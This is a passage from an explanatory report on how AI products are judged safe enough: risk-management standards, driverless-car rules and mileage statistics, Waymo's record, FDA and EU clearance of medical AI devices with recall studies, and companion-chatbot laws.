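8. Keep collecting information after sale and revise the estimates.

If a residual risk is still too high at step 7 and the company cannot practicably reduce it further, the company must show that the medical benefits outweigh the risk.

For the symptom chatbot, a safer design might be a model built to check for breathlessness before giving any information about asthma. A separate program that detects signs of an emergency and displays the ambulance number would be a protective measure. A disclaimer is last in priority because it is only a warning.

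ISO 14971 requires a company to have criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify them. When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, the company lists the possible consequences and uses that list to evaluate the risk. The developer of a companion chatbot would have to do this for the risk that a user dies by suicide.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act makes a similar method binding for high-risk systems, although these duties have been postponed until at least December 2027. The order of measures is the same, but Article 9 also covers fundamental rights, and developers must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. They must reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which, read literally, means they can't cite cost as a reason to do less. But Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by providing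 adequate technical information. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the Act sets no standard for that judgment. In practice, the developer makes it first, and a regulator may later disagree.

The best-known American text, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published it in 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out the context and who could be hurt), measure and manage. A company that followed it carefully would do much of what Article 9 requires. But NIST explicitly does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, and it counts damage to a company's own finances and reputation among the harms to manage. Its firmest advice is to stop developing or using a system while the risks are unacceptable, for example because severe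 harm is already occurring, but no agency checks whether companies do so.

The company that profits from the product makes the first judgement about whether it is safe enough. Article 9 requires the company to set the limit before testing. This gives some protection against wishful thinking, because a company that sees its results first can choose a limit just above them.

### The symptom chatbot in numbers

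All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose people consult the chatbot a million times a year.

| Input | Invented value | People left in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | | 1,000,000 |
| Share that are emergencies | 1% | 10,000 |
| Chance that the chatbot under-triages an emergency | 5% | 500 |
| Chance that the user follows the advice | 40% | 200 |
| Chance that the delay causes a serious injury | 10% | 20 |

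The estimate is 20 serious injuries per million consultations. If the developer had set a limit of 25, the chatbot would pass.

Now suppose 60% of users follow the wrong advice instead of 40%. The estimate rises to 30 and the chatbot fails, although its answers are as accurate as before. A chatbot that learned to write more reassuringly could fail for this reason alone.

The developer could retrain the model so that it misses 3% of emergencies, which would lower the estimate to 18. It could instead add a warning. If one in ten of the people who would have followed bad advice ignored it because of the warning, the estimate would fall to 27, still above the limit.

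The 5% is hard to take from a published test, because chatbots in the triage studies described earlier missed anywhere from 0% to 52% of emergencies, depending on the cases, the chatbot and the format of the answer. The example gives 68 injuries if the share is 17% and 200 if it is 50%. In some of the misses in those studies, the chatbot also recommended seeing a doctor the same day, a delay that is much less likely to injure someone than a week in bed.

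There is a subtler problem, which would remain even if every average in the table were correct. Suppose half of the emergencies are obvious, such as crushing chest pain, and half are subtle. The chatbot misses 1% of the obvious ones and 9% of the subtle ones, so the average is still 5%. Frightened people with obvious symptoms follow bad advice only 10% of the time, while people with subtle symptoms follow it 70% of the time, so that average is still 40%. The number who delay is then:

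(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.10) + (5,000 × 0.09 × 0.70) = 5 + 315 = 320

With a 10% chance of injury, this gives 32 injuries instead of 20, and the chatbot fails. The errors occur where people are most likely to believe them. To find this out, a developer would have to study real users, not just the chatbot's answers.

Also, not all 20 injuries are extra, since some of these people would have stayed at home even without a chatbot. Whether to subtract their injuries depends on which legal test applies.

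### Unreasonable, impracticable or worse than a good driver

The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that manufacturers have to argue before release that their automated vehicles meet this definition, and that this argument is scrutinized again if someone sues. The definition is flexible, but a company may not find out which risks count as unreasonable until after an accident.

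British workplace law instead requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that this means weighing the risk against the cost, time and trouble of removing it. The employer can stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

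Driverless cars are now compared with a careful and competent human driver. British courts are already familiar with this standard, because a person who drives below it commits the offence of careless driving.

The same car can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A driverless taxi might already crash less than a careful driver would, while a cheap software change would prevent a tenth of its remaining crashes. The taxi would pass the comparison with a careful driver without the change, but the "reasonably practicable" test would require the company to make it. The comparison has the advantage that a company can't excuse a car that drives worse than people do by showing that improvements would be expensive.

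Engineers have turned such ideas into criteria they can calculate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the options in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when a vehicle's equipment works as designed. One requires the risk to be as low as reasonably possible. Another, positive risk balance, requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. Others compare the new system's risk with that of an existing system, or with the lowest natural death rate in the population.

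The standard's example is automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes for no reason. The engineer divides the total distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. The system must brake wrongly no more than once per that distance on average, perhaps with an added safety factor. This limit is cautious because most false braking doesn't end in a crash, but it is also generous because the system can't prevent every collision by human drivers in return.

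### The UN's rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted on the same requirements twice because two treaties with overlapping memberships govern vehicle standards. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all of them in favour. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added the rules to a 1998 agreement that does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

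The 1958 version binds the countries that apply it. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law blog Inside Global Tech, explains that the 1998 version is a template that each country may adopt or not. The forum's officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they would do so only about a month after the vote.

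The rules cover systems that do all of the driving under defined conditions, including those that hand control back to a person when the conditions change. A manufacturer must specify these conditions, such as the types of road, speeds and weather. It then has four main duties:

- It must run a safety management system, meaning procedures and named responsibilities for finding and reducing risks from design until the vehicle leaves service, and auditors must examine it.
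- It must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
- It must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- It must monitor its vehicles in service, record safety data and report significant events to the authorities.

A safety case links claims about a system's safety to arguments and evidence. Its top claim might be that a driverless taxi is safe on the freeways of one state. One supporting claim would be that the taxi never drives into a closed lane. The argument might be that its sensors detect cones, barriers, signs and police cars, and that the taxi stops if they conflict. The evidence would be results from thousands of simulated closures, tests of staged closures on a track, and a record of real ones. An assessor can then look for situations the argument misses, such as a closure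 marked only by an officer waving a torch.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the draft set no quantitative limits on performance. Some requirements are absolute, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS means automated driving system), but a simple measurement can't show whether the system caused a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

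The general standard is that automated driving systems should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers largely decide how to measure this. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each company explain how it applies the standard. A company could compare its cars' crash record with human drivers' crash records or compare the cars' behaviour with good driving, and neither approach would count as better. Two companies could therefore meet the standard using different measures, which would make their results hard to compare.

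A safety case can miss serious hazards if the people preparing it assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but a public review by Charles Haddon-Cave later found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. A company that has spent billions on a driverless car has at least as strong a reason to assume the car is safe. The main remedy is audits by people who want to find flaws, so much depends on how good the assessors are.

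The effect in the United States is uncertain. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A safety case fits badly into that system, and Sidley thought the country "almost certainly" would not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that after the UN vote, every party to the 1998 agreement should start a process for bringing some or all of the template into its own rules, and should notify the UN in writing if it decides it can't. In July the Trump administration was also drafting its own requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

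### Britain's ten draft principles

Britain is taking the unusual step of giving general safety principles legal force. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles and have "particular regard" to it when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The secretary must also report every year on whether the vehicles' performance is consistent with the principles. Unlike the OECD's principles, these could be grounds for refusing a company authorisation if its car falls short.

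The draft is in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group;
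7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. suit the territory where they operate.

The minimum standard for automated vehicles is a careful and competent human driver. The Department for Transport considers this higher than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some of the 80 respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low, arguing that the public expects more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, as it does of trains and aircraft. Others objected that too much would depend on safety cases supplied by manufacturers. The department kept the standard because nobody had defined a higher one that it could measure, and because going beyond the UN's rules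 would probably delay cars that could save lives.

It also assumes that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, such vehicles will together be as safe as those drivers. This is the weakest step in the reasoning. A driving examiner who watches someone handle a junction well can assume the person has many other abilities, such as understanding a police officer's wave, that nobody can assume software has. The annual reports could reveal the problem, but only once the vehicles are on the road.

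The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS, which expects the Act to be fully in effect in the second half of 2027. ITS UK, a transport technology trade body, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government appears not to have published the final statement by early December. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covered criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in the capital, including road danger and how the cars deal with emergency services.

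### How many miles would prove it

Respondents also suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined, partly because British fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results for years.

Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n miles without a crash, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

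e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound, often called the rule of three. (It also explains why a chatbot that misses none of 30 emergencies could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.)

About 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher, a company would need:

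n = 3 / (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250 million miles without a single death

Britain's roads are safer, with about 5 deaths per billion vehicle miles, so the figure there is 600 million miles. A fleet of 500 taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 24 years to drive that far.

Even these distances are optimistic, because they assume no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as the average American driver would have three deaths in 250 million miles on average, and only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A fleet twice as safe would still have only a 22% chance. After one death, the required distance rises to about 395 million miles, and after two, to about 525 million.

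The assumptions of a constant rate and independent events are also doubtful. The rate changes as companies update their software, so miles driven by last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's. The events are not independent because a fault in shared software can cause a whole fleet to make the same mistake at once, whereas a person who misreads a road sign affects one car.

Betschinske and colleagues examined methods for reducing road testing and found that each had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace it. So a regulator has to approve a car before anyone can know its death rate, relying on the safety case and on monitoring after approval. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) similarly says that the true test will come from operational experience.

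### Waymo's record

Waymo has more of this experience than any other American operator. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles travelled up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Injury crashes are common enough for a statistically reliable comparison. If human drivers would have had 1,000 over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have had 180, and chance would typically move that count by only about 13 up or down. Earlier studies found fairly similar results. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

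These studies are open to two objections. Waymo supplied all the data and did much of the analysis, and the studies compare its cars with average drivers, while the British and UN standard is a careful driver. Even if careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as average drivers, though, Waymo's cars have 64% fewer than careful drivers. They would fail the comparison only if careful drivers had at least 82% fewer injury crashes than average. The results may not carry over to London, however, and the tenth draft principle would require a comparison with similar places.

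Waymo's record on deaths is encouraging so far, but it can't settle whether the company's cars have a lower death rate than the American average. Its 270 million miles would just clear the American threshold if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, but people have. In San Francisco in January 2025, for instance, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo was hardly at fault, but human statistics also include blameless drivers. With two deaths in 270 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 2.3 per 100 million miles, almost twice the American average.

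The critics' best argument is about unusual situations. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) accepts that a robotaxi may be safer than a person on an average road in normal conditions, but asks what it will do when conditions become disorderly. Within days, according to Fortune, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The 11 November ban came after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to run its cars on city streets.

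An average can hide a fault like this almost completely. Suppose, as an invented example, that one mile in 10,000 involves a road closure, and that in closures the cars have 20 times as many injury crashes as human drivers, while everywhere else they have 82% fewer. Their overall rate, as a share of the human rate, is:

(0.9999 × 0.18) + (0.0001 × 20) = 0.182

The headline figure would still be an 82% reduction, but workers in the closure would face 20 times the usual danger. Britain's sixth principle is supposed to protect this group.

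The November incidents would also count against a company under the first and eighth principles, on roadworks and emergency services, even though nobody was hurt. A regulator needs rules about behaviour, which can catch a dangerous fault before it injures anyone, and injury statistics, which can reveal a pattern of crashes that no examiner thought to test for. It also needs the power to act on either. In the United States, a manufacturer must recall a vehicle if a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, regardless of the fleet's average safety record. Carscoops reported on 30 November that Waymo had issued two safety recalls and did not yet have a fix for one of them.

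## Showing that a medical AI system works before it is sold

A company must submit evidence that its software works before selling it as a medical device. In the United States the FDA reviews the evidence, and in the EU an assessor hired by the manufacturer usually does. Neither always expects a study of patients, and how much testing to require before sale is one of the main disputes about medical AI.

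### Clearance by comparison

Most devices enter the American market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of federal device law. The maker picks a similar device that is already lawfully on sale, called a "predicate", and shows that its own product has the same intended use and that any differences in technology raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. If the FDA agrees that the two are "substantially equivalent", the maker can sell its product. This route doesn't require a prospective study, which enrols patients and then records what happens to them. Nearly all AI devices have used this route, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

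To show that a program can flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, its maker would typically test it on several hundred old X-rays. Radiologists decide which ones show a collapsed lung, and the maker compares the program's answers with theirs. The maker doesn't have to show that patients do better in a hospital that uses the program.

A maker without a suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, where it must show independently that its device is safe and effective. The highest-risk devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. A developer that wanted to sell a symptom chatbot as a device would probably have to start with De Novo. Competitors could then cite that chatbot as their predicate.

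The FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Lunde searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every device authorised by December 2025, and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial and only 3 to an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The makers of the other devices may well have tested them on stored scans, since tests of that kind don't have to be registered. But those tests measure only how often the program is right, not whether radiologists ignore its correct alerts or trust its wrong ones.

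Lunde also argues that gaps in evidence pass down chains of predicates. In a hypothetical chain, the first program catches 92% of collapsed lungs, and reviewers accept each successor as equivalent if it does no more than 2 percentage points worse than the program just before it. The fifth successor could catch only 82%, even if every maker reported its comparison honestly.

There is some evidence that a device is more likely to be recalled if its predicates, the earlier devices it was compared with to gain clearance, have been recalled. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) examined 35,176 devices of all kinds that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Companies had recalled 11.4% of them by the end of 2020. If a device's predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, its own chance of recall was 9.3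 percentage points higher than if they had none. Fewer than 1% of devices had such predicates, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 16 points.

Comparing a new product with its predecessor, instead of running a new trial, makes sense when the two barely differ, as with a new thermometer. It is less convincing for AI software, because two programs with the same purpose may have been trained on scans from different hospitals and may fail on different patients.

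### Outside assessors in the EU

EU device law sorts products into classes by risk. Makers of most products in the lowest class, class I, assess their own products. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is currently at least one class higher, so its maker needs a conformity assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. The notified body audits the maker's procedures for design and quality control and reviews the technical documents, in full for the riskiest products and by sampling for others. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years.

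The documents must include a clinical evaluation, in which the maker assembles the evidence that the device works safely in patients. EU law requires one for every device, so it is stricter on this point than the 510(k) route. But the maker can often rely on published studies, or on data from another device shown to be equivalent. Only implants and devices in the highest class normally need a new clinical study, so a European certificate doesn't prove that the device was tested in a trial.

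Many notified bodies are private companies that charge the manufacturers they assess. This gives them a commercial reason not to be much stricter than their competitors, although the authorities can withdraw the designation of a body they find too lax.

From August 2028, makers of AI devices that need a notified body must satisfy the AI Act as well as device law. The Act automatically classes these devices as high-risk, and the law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to cover the vast majority of AI devices. The Act mainly adds duties on the quality of training data, automatic record-keeping and human oversight. For example, the maker of the X-ray program would have to show that its data sufficiently represented the patients the program is meant for, whereas device law has no equally explicit duty about training data.

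A maker should not need two certificates, because the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment. Under the political deal behind the July 2026 amendment, the Commission can also limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. The industry association MedTech Europe had wanted to go further, with a single route through device law (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

The EU is revising its medical device law. *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), reports that an official evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the Commission's proposal of December 2025 would relax the classification of certain devices, end fixed five-year recertification and make assessment times more predictable. The proposal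 would also make device law the main source of AI requirements for medical devices.

RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee voted on 3 December 2026 for a version that largely keeps the proposal. Five days later, the member states agreed their position, which would also drop routine recertification for most products and streamline the rules for AI devices. The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) explains that negotiations can begin once the Parliament has adopted its position. The existing law applies until the two sides agree.

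If relaxed classification rules moved a diagnostic program down to class I, its maker could check it alone. The program would also escape the AI Act's high-risk duties, which apply only where an outside assessment is required. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing bodies, warned on the day of the committee's vote that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so it has a financial interest in keeping them, but the two laws are linked in this way. In *Medizinprodukte*, the association instead suggests lighter and cheaper assessments for manufacturers with a proven record of quality.

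### Approving changes in advance

A maker that changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to go back to the FDA. This is awkward for AI software, which the maker may want to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. FDA guidance asks for three things in a plan:

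- a description of the intended changes, such as retraining the X-ray program on images from a new type of scanner;
- a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and pass marks, and how the maker will release each update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The maker can then release any update that fits the plan and passes the tests. A change outside the plan, such as extending a program for adults to children, needs a new submission. A competitor that cites the device as a predicate has to compare its own product with the version that the FDA reviewed, not an updated one, which limits the drift that chains of predicates can cause.

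The size of the test strongly affects how well a plan protects patients. Suppose the cleared program catches 95% of collapsed lungs, and the plan requires every update to catch at least 92% in testing. A faulty update that really catches only 90% would still pass by luck 32% of the time in a test with 100 collapsed lungs, but only about 2% of the time in a test with 1,000.

Repeated attempts make the small test much weaker. If the company produced four such updates and tested each on 100 fresh cases, the chance that at least one would pass is:

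1 − (1 − 0.32)⁴ = 0.79

A good test plan has to set a pass mark, fix the number of test cases, and limit the number of attempts.

The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after sale. If the maker specified a change in the documents for the first assessment, that change doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't trigger a new assessment.

These plans suit a company that controls its own model. They work less well when a device runs on another company's general model, because the supplier can change or retire that model on its own schedule. Generative AI also makes it harder to decide what to test, because the same question can produce different answers. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It had received hundreds of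 comments by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The FDA has not yet turned the paper into rules.

The paper's framework would rate a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A program that orders drugs by itself would rank high on both, while one that drafts a leaflet for a doctor to check would rank low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach.

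### What the device regulators recommend

In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten principles of good machine learning practice. The forum is a voluntary group whose members include the American, European, Japanese and Chinese regulators. The principles are not binding and do not set minimum performance levels.

Several of the principles restate good scientific practice. A maker should keep its test data separate from its training data, so that a program can't pass by memorising the answers. It should test on patients like those the device will serve, under realistic clinical conditions, and compare the results with a suitable reference, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour. Other principles cover understanding the intended use, sound engineering and security, a model design that suits the available data, clear information for users, and monitoring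 after release, including the risks of retraining.

The most demanding principle is that makers should assess how well the person and the AI perform together. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, chatbots that could identify the right condition on their own often failed to help their users do so. For some products, a maker can get 510(k) clearance by testing only the software. EU device law requires makers to reduce the risk of errors in use, and the AI Act will require that people can oversee the system effectively, but neither sets a standard for how well the person and the AI perform together.

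A maker could ignore this principle and still sell its product lawfully, but that would be risky because the American, British and Canadian regulators that published an earlier version of the principles in 2021 also decide what evidence to ask for when they review a device.

### What recalls reveal about untested devices

If weak testing lets bad products through, recalls should be more common among untested devices. Lee and colleagues matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall database in November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed devices from authorisation until August 2024 and added problem reports from the United States and safety notices from 18 European countries.

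| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%), with 182 recall events | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of events within a year of clearance | Half of recalled devices within 458 days |
| Link to missing evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported clinical validation | Rate of recall 1.39 times as high if information on a clinical study was missing |
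| 95% interval for that link | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The 43% means that 79 of the 182 recall events happened within a year. Only 3.4% of all the devices had a first recall that early. The 43% also partly reflects how new many AI devices are, since a device cleared in 2023 could not have had a late recall by 2024. But Lee and colleagues still found a higher risk early on when they estimated how long devices go without a recall, allowing for different lengths of follow-up. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

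Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 events, and better clinical testing might have caught some of these. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault.

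In the data Ren and colleagues used, companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, 7.2% of those with no information about one, and 2.6% of those with a study. The threefold difference shrinks considerably when they use a statistical model to adjust for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology product, they estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study, 4.9% without one, and 5.4% if the information is missing.

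The interval for missing information, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still count it as a link because they accept any effect with at least an 80% probability of being in one direction. That threshold is lenient, so the result is best treated as tentative.

Hardware is one reason for the shrinkage. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of the software-only products. For example, a company might recall a scanner because its power supply overheats. If the scanner also had a minor AI feature that nobody had tested clinically, it would count as an untested AI device with a recall, though a trial of the AI would not have prevented the recall.

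The model could also understate the effect of testing on recalls, because it adjusts for problems reported after sale. If poor testing leads to those problems and the problems lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of the effect from the estimate.

Both studies start from the same FDA list, which weakens the support they give each other. The number of patients in clinical trials was the strongest predictor in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, but this adds little more support because the tool is based on Lee and colleagues' data.

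Neither study can show that missing evidence causes recalls. Devices were not randomly assigned to have a trial, and companies that pay for trials may also write better software and train their customers better. Both studies also depend on what companies made public. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), the source of Ren and colleagues' device data, found that only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with clinical studies had published details of the study design. A device counted as having a study may therefore have had a good trial or a very poor one.

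Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. In the United States, a recall may involve only a software patch or a corrected label, and the device can stay in use. A company may also recall a product before the fault has hurt anyone. But a program that misses one tumour in ten may never face a recall, because each missed tumour looks like an ordinary diagnostic error. A company that looks hard for faults will find more reasons to recall its products than one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, and companies could be fixing many AI faults through those updates.

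Researchers could get better evidence if the FDA began to require trials for one type of device from a fixed date. They could then compare the change in missed diagnoses after that date with the change for similar devices that the new rule didn't affect.

### Trials first or proof later

Trials before sale can expose a failure while it affects a few hundred volunteers, rather than patients at every hospital that buys the product. But they also delay patients' access to useful tools. Whether trials are worth the delay depends on how many tools fail and how much harm they do before someone notices.

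Suppose regulators delay 20 new tools by a year for trials, which catch every bad one. Each tool that works would have prevented 10 deaths in that year, and each one that fails would have caused 40:

- If 2 of the 20 fail, the trials prevent 80 deaths, but the delay costs 180.
- If 5 of the 20 fail, the trials prevent 200 deaths, and the delay costs 150.

The two sides balance when 4 of the 20 fail. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because few companies have measured whether their tools help patients. The balance would also differ between tools, since a program that only reorders a radiologist's queue probably can't do as much harm as one that tells a patient to go home.

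Trials also cost money that a start-up may not have, while a large manufacturer can spread the expense over many products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that a regulatory framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, but the concern about small firms is reasonable. Still, exempting small firms from testing altogether would be hard to justify. Lee and colleagues found that 97% of recalled devices from smaller public companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78% of those from established public companies and 40% of those from private companies.

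Lee and colleagues propose a middle course in which the FDA could issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming evidence. Tinglong Dai, the study's senior author, urged regulators in a news release to require proper human studies first or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (quoted in Optometry Times, 2025).

Under such a scheme, the FDA might clear the X-ray program for two years after a test on stored images. The maker and the FDA would agree beforehand on a study in working hospitals and on what it would measure, such as the time between scan and treatment. The clearance would become permanent if the results were good and end if they were bad or never arrived, without the FDA having to prove that the program was dangerous. A small company could pay for the study partly out of sales, and patients would have access to the program during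 the study.

The first patients would still bear the risk of an unproven tool, so the scheme is better suited to products whose errors a doctor can catch than to a chatbot that advises patients without a doctor involved. Regulators may also hesitate to let a clearance lapse once hospitals depend on the product. The FDA has had this difficulty with drugs it approved early on condition of further trials, some of which companies took years to finish. The maker of an AI product may also retrain it several times before the study ends, so the agreement would have to specify which updates the results can cover.

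Europe is moving away from expiry dates while American researchers are recommending them. The five-year certificate is weaker than Lee and colleagues' proposal because renewing it doesn't necessarily require a new study, but it gives the notified body a fixed date to reconsider the evidence. The member states would keep a one-off reassessment after five years for higher-risk products such as artificial heart valves. They could extend this reassessment to AI devices that reached the market without a prospective study.

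## Protecting people who confide in chatbots

A company can offer teenagers a companion chatbot without the evidence required for a medical device, because device law and the EU's list of high-risk uses normally exclude such products. Several American states and China have written rules for these chatbots, including what they may say to a child and what the company must do in a crisis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

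### The laws in outline

California has legislated on chatbots twice in a year. The first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every company that offers companion chatbots to Californians to have a protocol for suicidal users, and it adds a few protections for users the company knows are minors.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old in the ChatGPT suicide case described earlier. The full text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) is several times as long as SB 243, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) point out that both laws define a companion chatbot by what it can do. A general chatbot that remembers its users and can meet their social needs may therefore count, even if its developer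 markets it for homework.

Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in California's protections for known minors. It deletes SB 243's protections with no delayed start date, so the deletion appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements take effect six months later. Companies probably won't remove their break reminders just for those six months, but California law would no longer require them.

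The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans twelve "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. It covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, except narrow tools for customer service or work. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January.

China's rules, issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They exclude customer service and study tools that involve no such interaction.

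| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a minor's protections | Users the operator knows are minors | Everyone, unless the operator determines age | Everyone, unless the operator determines age | Users the provider identifies as minors |
| Time | Reminder every three hours | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes it | No limit | Reminder every two hours; optional limits for minors |
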